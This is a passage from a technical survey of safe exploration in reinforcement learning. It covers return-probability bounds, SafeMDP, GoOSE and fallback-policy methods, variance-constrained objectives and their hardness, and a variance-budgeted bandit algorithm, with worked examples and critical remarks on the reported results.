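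The difficulty arises because one unknown variable can control doors in several places. A designer cannot simply rule out these links by assumption, because they also let an agent learn about a place before going there.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact probability with a lower bound that a computer can calculate. They plan in the average version of the environment but subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. In their terrain tests, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) for a move that is possible with probability q. In one case, the way back crosses an unseen square that is passable with probability 0.8, so each attempt has a penalty of 0.32. In the average version, the agent can retry until it gets through, which takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4. The bound is 0.6, while the true probability of getting back is 0.8. The method is safe here, but it estimates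 the risk of not getting back as 0.4, twice the true value.

With this bound, the algorithm first finds the best return policy. It then finds the exploration policy expected to reveal the most among those that meet the bound. After every step, it updates its belief, treats the current state as the new home and plans again.

The method was tested in a simulation of the Mars Science Laboratory, a NASA rover, on a map of a real 2 by 1 kilometre area. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb slopes of only up to 5°, so it could easily enter places it could not leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table gives the information gained about the terrain, measured as the fall in the entropy of the height model.

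| Required probability of return | Information gained | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average version without penalties did as badly, even with a required probability of 0.98. In this environment, the constraint improved exploration as well as safety. But the guarantee applies separately at each planning step, so a 2% risk that the agent may take repeatedly can add up to a large one over 15,000 steps.

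### SafeMDP: exploring a map of unknown hazards

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) present SafeMDP, an algorithm for an agent that knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. A safety function must stay at or above a threshold h, and the agent learns the function's values from noisy measurements. Any return path that exists works every time, so Moldovan and Abbeel's first counterexample does not apply, and SafeMDP can label individual states as safe.

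The algorithm needs a seed of safe states between which the agent can already move safely. It then repeats these steps:

1. It marks the states that pass SafeOpt's pessimistic test.
2. From the marked states, it approves those that the agent can enter in one move from the previously approved set and leave again, through marked states, back to that set. The way back may take any number of moves.
3. It lists the approved states where a good measurement could reveal further safe states, and picks the one with the widest confidence interval.
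4. The agent takes the shortest safe path to that state, measures the safety function there and updates the Gaussian process.

It stops when no state on the list has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε. Some hazards depend on the direction of travel, so the designer adds an extra state for each action. Driving down a slope can then count as safe even when driving up it does not.

Turchetta and colleagues made the same kinds of assumption as SafeOpt, including a known norm bound and Lipschitz constant. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent both never enters an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable region to within ε after a finite number of measurements. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee, this one covers the entire search.

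The test again used Martian terrain, this time an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater and a steep hill. The rover could climb 30°, and the researchers set the threshold at a more cautious 25°. They compared SafeMDP with four simplified strategies over 525 rounds, stopping a run at its first unsafe action:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
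| Safe, but not aiming to expand the safe area | No unsafe action, but covered only a small part of the area |
| Checks safety, ignores the way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Checks the way back, ignores safety | Drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random movement | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The comparison shows that the agent needs both checks, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the researchers tuned the model to the terrain and used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. They did so because a guarantee over many steps makes the agent very cautious.

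### GoOSE: checking only what matters

SafeMDP maps the whole area it can safely reach, even if the agent needs only one route through it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration) to reduce this unnecessary exploration. GoOSE works on top of an ordinary learning algorithm, called the oracle, that ignores safety. GoOSE keeps two sets of states. The *pessimistic set* contains states that are safe, reachable and returnable even if the safety function takes its lowest plausible values. The *optimistic set* contains states that would meet these conditions if the function took its highest plausible values.

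1. The oracle suggests a state from the optimistic set.
2. If the state is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there, and the oracle learns from the result.
3. If not, GoOSE looks for uncertain states that would help to settle whether the suggestion is safe, such as those on the cheapest route towards it. It then measures the safety function at an approved state that could show one of them to be safe.
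4. It updates both sets and repeats the previous step until the suggested state either enters the pessimistic set or drops out of the optimistic one. In the latter case the oracle makes a new suggestion.

GoOSE also updates the pessimistic set faster. If ten states form a chain in which each guarantees the safety of the next, SafeMDP needs nine rounds to include them all, while GoOSE needs one. Its safety guarantee is similar to SafeMDP's, and its worst-case number of measurements has the same form. GoOSE approaches that worst case only if the oracle's suggestions require exploring the whole area.

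The researchers tested it on finding a safe path to a given goal and compared it with SafeMDP and with SEO, a 2018 algorithm by Wachi and others. In 800 randomly generated worlds, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. They then used maps from 16 places on Mars for 64 scenarios. The table gives the Mars results as percentages of SafeMDP's figures:

| Algorithm | Measurements before the first safe path | Cost of the route travelled | Computing time per round |
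|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

SEO drove far less because it minimises travel, whereas GoOSE minimises measurements. But SEO may fail to find a safe path even when one exists. For a rover that uses more energy driving than measuring, GoOSE would need a different rule for choosing where to measure. The confidence intervals again had a fixed width instead of the theoretical one. The researchers fitted the model to each site using 1,000 measurements at random locations. In practice, these measurements could come from satellite images.

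### Replacing the Gaussian process

All these Gaussian process methods slow down as data accumulate, because doubling the number of measurements makes each update take about eight times as much computation. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update regardless of the amount of data. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, otherwise explores much like SafeMDP, then looks for the policy with the highest reward inside the approved area.

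With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is in a safe state at every step. The proof requires finitely many states, known deterministic transitions, an initial set of states known to be safe, a known noise scale and a known Lipschitz constant. It does not require a bound on the norm. After a finite exploration phase, the policy is also close to the best one within the approved area.

On a random 20 × 20 grid, neither CoLSafe-MDP nor SNO-MDP, a Gaussian process method from 2020, made an unsafe move. On a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP made none and SNO-MDP made one. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds and SNO-MDP in 10.73. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP approved 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP 674. The 1,979 cannot be a count of different squares, because the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. The comparison also favours CoLSafe-MDP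 because they ran SNO-MDP with a rule that ends its exploration early. The timing advantage is more convincing, although CoLSafe-MDP needed more steps to explore.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

A robot arm or a car has a continuous range of states, and its designer rarely knows exactly how it will respond to an action. Such an agent cannot list the states from which it can return, but it can keep a cautious policy in reserve and make sure it can always switch to that policy in time.

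Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this in an algorithm called SOOPER. The cautious policy comes from a simulator or from existing data. It may perform poorly, but it must stay within the cost limit d under every version of the environment that the initial data leave plausible. The agent learns a model of how the system moves. Before each action it checks whether

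cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

where Q is a pessimistic forecast of the total cost if the agent takes action a now and the cautious policy acts from then on. The forecast adds a penalty at each step where the model's prediction is uncertain. If the check fails, the cautious policy acts instead.

For example, suppose the limit is 25, the agent has used 12 and there is no discounting. If the forecast is 9, the total is 21 and the agent goes ahead. If the forecast is 14, the total is 26 and the agent switches to the cautious policy. As the model improves, the uncertainty penalty shrinks and the agent does so less often.

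The agent trains inside its learned model, where a run ends whenever the check fails. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid handing control to that policy when it can do better itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training run, and that the average shortfall in reward tends to zero. The proof assumes normally distributed disturbances, known Lipschitz constants, a known norm bound on the dynamics and a cautious policy that is safe. Their practical version uses neural networks, to which the norm bound does not directly apply.

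SOOPER was tested on five simulated tasks whose dynamics were changed after the cautious policy was trained, to imitate the move to the real world. Its largest recorded cost during training, averaged over 128 runs in the standard set-up, stayed within the limit on all five. The cost also stayed within the limit when SOOPER learned from camera images and when the cautious policy came only from recorded data. In the final test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward and met the cost constraint throughout.

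*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of SOOPER's designers, presents SBSRL, an algorithm that needs no switch during the run. It generates many possible models of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below the limit, with a margin, in every model. If one sampled model is close enough to the real dynamics, the policy is also safe in reality.

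SBSRL also requires the policy to visit states whose total predictive uncertainty is at least a set amount. This minimum is the reverse of a variance limit, and it makes the agent explore only when the highest-reward policy would yield too little information. When no safe policy can meet the minimum, the algorithm stops exploring.

The guarantee is again that the expected cost stays within the limit in every run, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It assumes normally distributed disturbances, a known norm bound B and at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under all initially plausible models. It also requires a number of sampled models that grows exponentially with the number of state variables and with B². With four state variables, B = 2, a typical value of 3 for the term that measures the required closeness and δ = 0.05, that number is about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues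 found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller samples.

In simulation, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart without exceeding the limit in any training round across five repetitions. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. In three repetitions on a real race car, SBSRL stayed safe throughout and improved on its starting policy, while the version that checked only the average model had higher collision costs.

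These results again concern average cost, not single runs. Both methods also assume that someone resets the system after each run, so they don't model effects that last into the next run, such as a broken axle. Both papers list learning without resets as an open problem.

### Changing only the actions that approach a limit

If the designer does know how the system moves, the agent can correct each action before taking it. ATACOM, one such method, splits an action near a limit into a part that runs along the limit and a part that points towards or away from it. It shrinks the second part, so a drone next to a wall can fly along the wall but only creep towards or away from it. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid slowing the movement away by calculating whether the action would move the constraint value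 towards its limit, and ignoring that constraint if it would not.

As with ATACOM, the constraints are guaranteed to hold at every time step if the model and the constraints are exact. The effect of the controls must also be proportional to their size, and the agent must have enough control to cancel the system's own drift when it reaches a limit. This matters for the drone flying at a wall, because a correction that comes when the drone is already too close cannot stop it.

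Magliano and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with 15 repetitions per experiment. The tasks were air hockey with an industrial robot arm, a simpler version with a flat three-joint arm, and a drone that followed a moving target around a pillar. To measure violations, they added up how far the agent exceeded its limits over a run. The totals were close to but not exactly zero for both the old and the new method. The new method learned faster and usually had equal or lower totals, except early in training, when its freer movement led to more violations. On the industrial arm, faster strokes may have caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller.

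In another set of tests on the flat arm, the agent learned the constraints from data instead of relying on exact formulas. The original procedure began with a period of unconstrained movement. When Magliano and colleagues removed that period, fixed the safety margin and had the agent learn only the immediate constraints, it learned faster and committed fewer violations. These changes worked in a version of the task where the agent sets the arm's velocity directly and can stop at once. If momentum keeps the system moving, the agent also has to predict violations that its current motion will cause later.

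## Limiting the variance of the return

A limit on cost needs a signal for harm, which someone has to supply. A limit on the variance of the return needs only the reward. The agent has to

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to V(π) ≤ b

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, V(π) is the variance of its return from run to run, and b is the limit. This is outcome variance, so more data about a policy does not reduce it. A limit of 25 means that the standard deviation of the return may be at most 5.

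Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give two examples of where such a limit makes sense. A fund manager who rebalances a portfolio during the year may care about both the mean and the variance of the year's return. A manufacturer that deposits material on a surface wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants its components to be alike, so low variance is part of its goal. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Deep RL*, add the example of robots that care for old people, where a small change in what the robot does could have devastating results. For these robots, low variance is a proxy for safety, and may be a poor one.

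### An equation for the variance

The expected return from a state equals the reward now plus the discounted expected return from the next state. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave a similar equation for the variance. Suppose the agent is in state s, receives reward r and moves to state s′. Its return is r + γB, where B is its return from s′ onwards and γ is the discount factor. The variance of this sum has two parts. One comes from not knowing which state will be next, since some states are worth more than others. The other is the variance that remains once the next state is known. Multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ², so

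V(s) = Var[r + γJ(s′)] + γ² E[V(s′)]

Sobel's own example uses γ = 0.5. In one state, the agent can take a steady option that gives a reward of 1.5 at every step, for a discounted return of 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 3. Or it can wait with no reward for a 20% chance, at each step, of moving to a state that gives 10 at every step and is worth 20. Waiting has an expected return of 3.33, slightly more than the steady option. The first part of its variance V is 11.11. The second part is 0.25 × 0.8 × V, because the agent is still waiting after the next step in 80% of cases. Solving for V gives 13.89, so with a variance limit of 10 the agent has to take the steady option.

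Tamar and colleagues derived the same kind of equation for runs that end, without discounting. Both versions are linear for a given policy and known transition probabilities. This makes the policy's variance easy to calculate, but finding the best policy within the variance limit is much harder.

### Why working backwards fails

The standard way to find the policy with the highest expected return is *dynamic programming*, which finds the best action for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the first. This works because a better continuation from every next state can never make the whole run worse on average. Sobel showed that variance lacks this property, using an example with two states and γ = 0.5.

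In an example with a discount factor of 0.5, an empty state gives no reward, and a rewarding state gives 1 at every step forever, for a return of 2. From the empty state, the agent can plan to stay there, which always returns 0, or to move to the rewarding state at the next step, which always returns 1. Both plans have zero variance. Their variances differ if the same random step comes before each plan. Half of the time, this step leads to the rewarding state, and otherwise it leaves the agent in the empty state, where it follows its plan. With the plan to stay, the whole run returns 0 or 1, and the variance is 0.25. With the plan to move, it returns 0.5 or 1, and the variance is 0.0625. The identical first step makes the variances unequal because variance also depends on how far apart the *mean* returns of the possible next states are.

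The best action can also depend on what the agent has already earned. In an example by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent may either stop with nothing or accept a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance. After the gamble, it chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. The variance of its total reward must be zero. An agent that ignores its past rewards has to refuse the gamble, since its total would vary, and it earns nothing. An agent that remembers them can accept the gamble, then take the 1 if the gamble paid 0 and the 0 if it paid 1, so that its total is always 1.

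An agent that must keep the variance of its return small may turn down a free reward after a lucky start. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that it may even seek losses if its early rewards were unexpectedly large. For example, a fund manager under such a limit could have a reason to make losing trades in December after a very good year.

Random choices can also help. Suppose one option always pays 0, another has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the variance limit is 0.5. An agent that must commit to one option has to take the first. If it instead takes the second with probability 0.29, its mean is 0.29 and its variance is just within the limit. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the agent can choose well using only the time, the current state, its total reward so far and a source of random numbers.

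### Hard even when the environment is known

Linear programming finds the best policy in a small, known environment when the limit is on expected cost. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is NP-hard when the limit is on variance instead, even if the question is only whether some policy has zero variance.

Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is possible for 3, 5 and 8, since 3 + 5 = 8, but not for 3, 5 and 7, since their total is odd. Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn the list into an environment. Half of the runs end at once with a return of 0. In the others, the agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to add that number to its return or subtract it. The variance is zero only if these longer runs also return exactly 0, so the agent has to find an equal split, which no known method does quickly for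 every list.

If the policy may depend only on the time and the current state, the problem stays hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1. If the policy may also use the total reward so far and choose actions at random, small rewards make the problem easier. If rewards are whole numbers from −10 to 10 and each run lasts 100 steps, the total can take at most 2,001 values, so a computer can treat each combination of state and total as a separate state. Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars makes the number of possible totals about 100 times larger, so this approach is not efficient in general.

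Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the larger set of states to find an approximate solution. The variance equals E(R²) − J², where R is the return of one run and J is the mean return. E(R²) and J are linear in the probabilities of the final totals, but the variance is not, because J is squared. Their algorithm therefore divides the possible values of J into narrow intervals. For each interval, it uses linear programming to find the lowest possible E(R²), which gives an estimate of the lowest variance for means in that interval.

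*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes dynamic programming work again for a related problem, maximising J − λV with a fixed weight λ. It replaces the variance with the average of (R − y)², where R is the total reward and y is a target for it. This average is never below the variance, and it equals the variance when y is the mean return. For a fixed target, the agent only has to track how much of the target is left, and it can plan backwards as usual. The algorithm then searches for the best y.

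In the example with the gamble, take λ = 3 and y = 1. If the gamble pays 0, the remaining target is 1 and the agent takes the 1. If the gamble pays 1, taking another 1 would give a score of 2 − 3 × (2 − 1)² = −1, while taking 0 gives a score of 1, so the agent takes 0. The method therefore finds the policy that needs memory, but the underlying difficulty remains because the number of possible remaining targets can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

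### Why small improvements can get stuck

Learning algorithms usually improve a policy in small steps. Tamar and colleagues show, with an eight-state example, why this can fail under a variance limit. Each run has two steps, and at each step the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of −1. A policy that always makes the same choices returns −2, 0 or 2, with no variance. A mean of 1 is possible only if some runs return more than others. The way to get it with the least variance is to take the 1 at one step and choose between 1 and −1 with equal probability at the other. The return is then 0 or 2, and the variance is 1.

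Suppose that the variance limit is 0.5 and that the agent starts with a policy that chooses 1 at the first step and −1 at the second, so its return is always 0. The agent can improve by choosing 1 at the second step with some small probability, but the variance reaches the limit when that probability is about 0.15 and the mean return is about 0.29. The best policy chooses 1 both times and always returns 2, with no variance. Every gradual path to it from the starting policy passes through policies with a variance of at least 1.

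If two policies are within a limit on expected cost, so is any random mixture of them. This is not true of variance, because two policies with no variance but different returns can have a mixture with a variance of 1. Paternain and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted penalty on cost gives the same optimal value as the limit. Their proof relies on a mixture's expected cost being the weighted average of its policies' expected costs, so it does not extend to variance.

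### Learning with a squared penalty

Because the exact problem is so hard, Tamar and colleagues settle for a policy that no small change can improve. Their algorithm replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises

J − λ · max(0, V − b)²

where λ is a fixed weight. A policy within the limit has no penalty. A policy with a variance of 25 and a limit of 20 has a penalty of 25λ.

The algorithm keeps running estimates of the mean, J̃, and of the variance, Ṽ. After each run with return R it makes three updates:

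J̃ ← J̃ + α(R − J̃)

Ṽ ← Ṽ + α(R² − J̃² − Ṽ)

θ ← θ + βwz, with w = R − 2λ · max(0, Ṽ − b) · (R² − 2J̃R)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy, and α and β are step sizes. The vector z is the direction in which a change of θ makes the actions of this run more likely. The number w decides how strongly the algorithm moves in that direction. (The published formula has 2J̃ where the derivation in the same paper gives 2J̃R.)

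The table shows w for five possible returns when the estimated mean is 10, the limit is 20 and λ is 0.1.

| Return of the run | w if Ṽ is within the limit | w if Ṽ is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 38 |
| 6 | 6 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 |
| 14 | 14 | 98 |
| 18 | 18 | 54 |

Only the differences within a column matter, since adding the same number to every w has no effect on average. While the estimated variance is within the limit, the algorithm gives the most weight to runs with the highest return. When the variance exceeds the limit, it gives the most weight to runs that end near the average, so an unusually good run with a return of 18 gets less than half the weight of an ordinary one.

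The algorithm updates its estimates quickly and its policy slowly, so the policy step size β has to shrink faster than the estimate step size α. It keeps running estimates because the update needs the product of the mean return and its gradient, and a single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of that product. If the policy changes slowly enough, the running estimates stay close to the true values. Tamar and colleagues proved that, under this condition and some smoothness assumptions, the policy converges to a local optimum of the penalised objective.

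These updates do not check a policy before the agent uses it. Suppose the first policy has a variance of 100, the limit is 20, Ṽ starts at 0 and α is 0.05. Even if J̃ is already accurate, Ṽ takes about five runs on average to pass 20, and until then there is no penalty. After that, the policy changes slowly, by design, and every run until the variance falls to 20 uses a policy above the limit.

The final policy's variance may also be slightly above the limit, because the squared penalty is almost flat there. If each extra unit of variance adds 0.1 to the mean return, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the limit by 0.5 when λ is 0.1 and by 0.05 when λ is 1. Tamar and colleagues therefore suggest solving the problem with one λ, then raising λ and continuing from the previous solution.

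### The portfolio experiment

Tamar and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated investor with two assets. The liquid asset pays a fixed interest rate, and the investor can sell it at any time. The risky asset pays a rate that switches at random between a high and a low value. The investor must hold it for a fixed number of steps before selling, and it may default and pay nothing. At each step, the investor decides whether to move a fixed share of the available cash into the risky asset. The reward is the logarithm of the return.

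They trained one policy for each of three objectives:

- **Highest mean return.** This policy took the most risk and earned the most.
- **Highest mean return with a variance below 20.** This policy earned less and took less risk.
- **Highest Sharpe ratio**, which is the mean return divided by its standard deviation. This policy almost never bought the risky asset.

The third policy's caution surprised them, and they suggest that other risk measures may be better than the Sharpe ratio. The policy was probably cautious because the ratio becomes very large when the standard deviation is close to zero. An investment with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a ratio of 10, while one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 has a ratio of 2.5. A limit on variance avoids this problem because variance below the limit does not affect the choice.

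The experiment shows that the algorithm can trade return for lower variance in the setting that suits it best, where an investor has only money at stake and the reward measures it. Tamar and colleagues call their financial model rather simplistic.

### Learning the weight on variance

A designer who uses a fixed λ has to guess how heavy the penalty should be. In *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014) instead treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm adjusts during learning. They argue that people usually find it easier to name an acceptable variance than the ideal trade-off between mean and variance.

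Their algorithms are *actor-critic* methods, in which the actor changes the policy and the critic estimates how good the current policy is. Here the critic estimates the expected return and the expected square of the return, which together give the variance. The critic learns fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest, so the slower parts stay nearly fixed while the faster ones adjust.

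With discounting, the exact gradient of the variance is hard to estimate because it involves the gradient of the expected return at every state, not just the starting state. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh avoid calculating it by simulating one trajectory with the current policy and another with small random changes to all the policy's parameters. The difference between the two results gives a rough estimate of the gradient. For a policy with 1,000 parameters, this method takes two simulations instead of the 2,000 needed to change the parameters one at a time.

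They proved that the algorithms converge to a local solution whose variance is within the limit. The proof does not cover the policies used before convergence, so this method also allows the agent to try policies whose variance exceeds the limit.

In their test, the agent controlled traffic lights and tried to keep the number of vehicles in a simulated road network low. The variance limit was meant to make delays more predictable for drivers. The variance-limited versions had a lower variance than the ordinary ones but a higher average cost. Some drivers might prefer a slightly longer trip that always takes about the same time. The test did not measure accidents, so the benefit it shows is predictability rather than safety.

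### The variance of the reward at each step

Some methods limit how much the reward varies from step to step instead of how much the total varies from run to run. *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, from 1989, penalised variability in the stream of rewards. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh also use this measure, for agents that run indefinitely and maximise their average reward per step, ρ. The variance is the long-run average of (r − ρ)², where r is the reward at each step.

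The two measures can differ enormously. Each of the following policies runs for 100 steps, and its reward at each step is 0 or 2:

| Policy | Variance per step | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 1 | 100 |
| Tosses one coin at the start, then gets the same reward at every step | 1 | 10,000 |

These policies all have the same variance per step, so a limit on it allows either all of them or none. The last row shows the largest possible variance of the total, which is the variance per step times the square of the number of steps. A low enough limit per step therefore also limits the variance of the total, but it rules out the first policy, whose total never varies. Tamar and colleagues chose the variance of the total because the variance per step does not depend on the order of events.

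The variance per step is easier to work with, however. Zhong and colleagues use the fact that ρ² is the highest value of 2yρ − y² over all numbers y. For a fixed y and a fixed multiplier λ, the agent then faces an ordinary learning problem with the reward

(1 + 2λy)r − λr²

With λ = 1 and y = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 2 and 2, so the agent gains nothing by earning 2 instead of 1. The algorithm updates the policy, λ and y in turn.

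Zhong and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds a globally optimal policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes very wide neural networks. It does not contradict the hardness results of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, which concern the variance of the total reward.

### Variance compared with other measures of spread

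Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, tested how well variance works in practice against eight alternatives. They used each measure as a penalty with a fixed weight, not as a limit. The main alternatives were:

- **Standard deviation**, the square root of the variance.
- **Gini deviation**, half the average difference between the returns of two independent runs. Variance is half the average *squared* difference.
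- **Mean deviation**, the average distance of a return from the mean.
- **CVaR deviation**, the gap between the mean return and the average of the worst returns, such as the worst 10%.
- **Semi-variance**, which counts only returns below the mean, and its square root, the semi-standard deviation.

In the first test, an agent had to cross a maze. The shortest path led through a square with a random reward, and a longer path avoided it. With variance or semi-variance as the penalty, learning was unstable and working settings were hard to find. The other seven measures led the agent to the longer path, although some did so less reliably when the random reward followed an unusual distribution.

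The squared return in the gradient causes the instability. When a return doubles from 100 to 200, its square rises from 10,000 to 40,000, so a few runs can dominate an update. Shrinking all the rewards doesn't simply solve this, because the same penalty weight may then lead to a different policy. For example, measuring money in dollars instead of cents makes the mean 100 times smaller and the variance 10,000 times smaller.

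The second test was a simulated lunar lander. Landing on the right half of the ground added a random bonus or loss with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The agent landed on the left in more than 80% of runs with each of four measures: CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation and semi-standard deviation. With standard deviation as the measure, it did so in less than 60% of runs. In two simulated robot tasks, variance and semi-variance again failed to produce a reasonable policy. In one of these tasks, which used a running robot, every other measure led to a higher return than ordinary learning with no penalty.

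Luo and colleagues conclude that CVaR deviation and Gini deviation are the most consistent. Their tests show how well each measure reduces the spread of returns, but not whether a smaller spread makes an agent safer. For example, the right half of the landing ground had a noisier reward than the left but was no more dangerous.

### Does low variance mean safety?

Suppose a delivery robot can use one of four routes.

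| Route | Return | Mean | Variance | Chance of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quiet streets | Always 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: a fast road | 10, or −90 after a crash | 9 | 99 | 1% |
| C: through a private garden | Always 7 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| D: through a gate that is locked half of the time | 0 or 16 | 8 | 64 | 0 |

On route C the robot crushes the owner's plants on every run, and the reward doesn't include this damage. On route D it sometimes finds the gate locked and returns without delivering, which harms nobody.

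| Rule | Route the agent picks |
|---|---|
| No constraint | B |
| Variance of at most 50 | C |
| Chance of harm of at most 0.1% | D |

The variance limit rules out the dangerous road, but it also rules out the harmless gate and leaves the robot with C, the garden route, which does damage every time. Lowering the limit does not help, because C has no variance. If the robot may also choose its route at random on each run, it can raise its mean return to 7.98 within the limit by taking the fast road in 49% of runs and the garden in the others. It then does harm in more than half of its runs.

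García and Fernández list several objections to variance as a measure of risk, and the routes illustrate most of them. One is that variance is a poor indicator of rare disasters. Route B, whose worst return is −90, has a mean of 9 and a variance of 99. A route that returns either about −1 or about 19 with equal chance has the same mean and variance.

Another objection is that a variance limit penalises returns above the average as much as returns below it. If the only alternative to route D always returned 0, a limit of 50 would force the robot to take that alternative, although D never returns less and returns more half of the time.

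Semi-variance fixes this second problem. Route D has a semi-variance of 32 and route B has one of 98, so with a limit of 50, B is ruled out and the robot picks D. But with a limit of 20, the robot picks C again. Route C gives the same return every time, so no measure of spread can reveal the damage there. Nor can any other measure calculated from the return alone.

The main argument for limiting variance is that nobody has to define harm. A limit on the chance of harm requires a list of harmful states, and the designer may not know which states belong on it. García and Fernández point out that methods for learning the probability of harm also need the agent to visit those states repeatedly, which means repeated helicopter crashes or bankruptcies. The variance limit ruled out the fast road because a crash greatly reduced the return, even though nobody had labelled crashes as harmful. This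 argument is strongest in finance, where the harm is a loss of money and the reward records it in full. It is much weaker for a robot working among people, whose reward may cover only its deliveries.

Even in finance, the agent has to experience a rare loss before it can measure the variance it causes. After 50 runs on a route like B, there is about a 61% chance that the agent has not seen a crash. It would then estimate a mean of 10 and a variance of zero, and would choose that route under any variance limit.

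## Keeping every trial's variance within a budget

The algorithms for limiting the variance of the return let the agent run policies above the limit while it learns. Hou, Tan and Zhong (2023), in *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, enforce a stricter rule that applies to every trial. They study a simpler setting, the *multi-armed bandit*, in which the agent chooses among the same options, called *arms*, in every trial and its choices do not change any state.

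In their version, the agent picks a set of up to K items out of L in each round. It earns the sum of the items' rewards and sees each reward separately. Their example is an influencer who can post up to K of L available ads each day and earns money when people click on them. Each item has a mean reward and an outcome variance, both unknown at first. The rule for T rounds is

P(every set chosen in rounds 1 to T has a total variance below the budget) ≥ 1 − δ

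Like SafeOpt's guarantee, this one covers the whole run. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) instead requires the expected reward in each round to stay above a floor with a chosen probability. For a guarantee covering the whole run, the designer has to choose risk levels that add up to at most δ over all rounds.

The total variance here is the sum of the items' variances, which equals the variance of the set's reward only if the items are uncorrelated. Ten items with a variance of 0.05 each have a total variance of 0.5, but if their rewards always rise and fall together, the variance of the set's reward is 5.

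As with the delivery robot's garden route, a low-variance choice can still be harmful. For the influencer, the danger is an ad that tricks people into giving away personal information. A fraudulent ad with a click rate of 2% has a variance of about 0.02, while a harmless one with a click rate of 10% has a variance of 0.09, so tightening the variance budget would exclude the harmless ad first.

### Two bounds on each item's variance

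Hou and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no item's variance can exceed 0.25. With a budget of 1, any four items are safe together. These small sets serve as the safe seed, so nobody has to supply one. If the budget is below 0.25, even a single untried item may exceed it, and the agent has no set it can be sure is safe to start with.

The algorithm, PASCombUCB, calculates the variance of each item's rewards so far, σ̂², and puts a margin around it:

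upper bound = min(σ̂² + β, 0.25)

lower bound = max(σ̂² − β′, 0)

Both margins shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the item. The upper bound's margin β widens as δ shrinks, because an upper bound that is too low could lead to an unsafe trial. The lower bound's margin β′ does not depend on δ, because an error there can reduce reward but cannot make a trial unsafe.

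Adding up the bounds of its items gives an upper and a lower bound for any set. A set is *empirically safe* if its upper bound is within the budget, and *possibly safe* if its lower bound is. After trying every item at least twice in sets that are certain to be safe, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Among the possibly safe sets, it finds the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the mean reward.
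2. It goes through that set item by item and adds each item to the current group. When an item would push the group's upper bound over the budget, it starts a new group.
3. It plays each group in a round of its own and updates the bounds.

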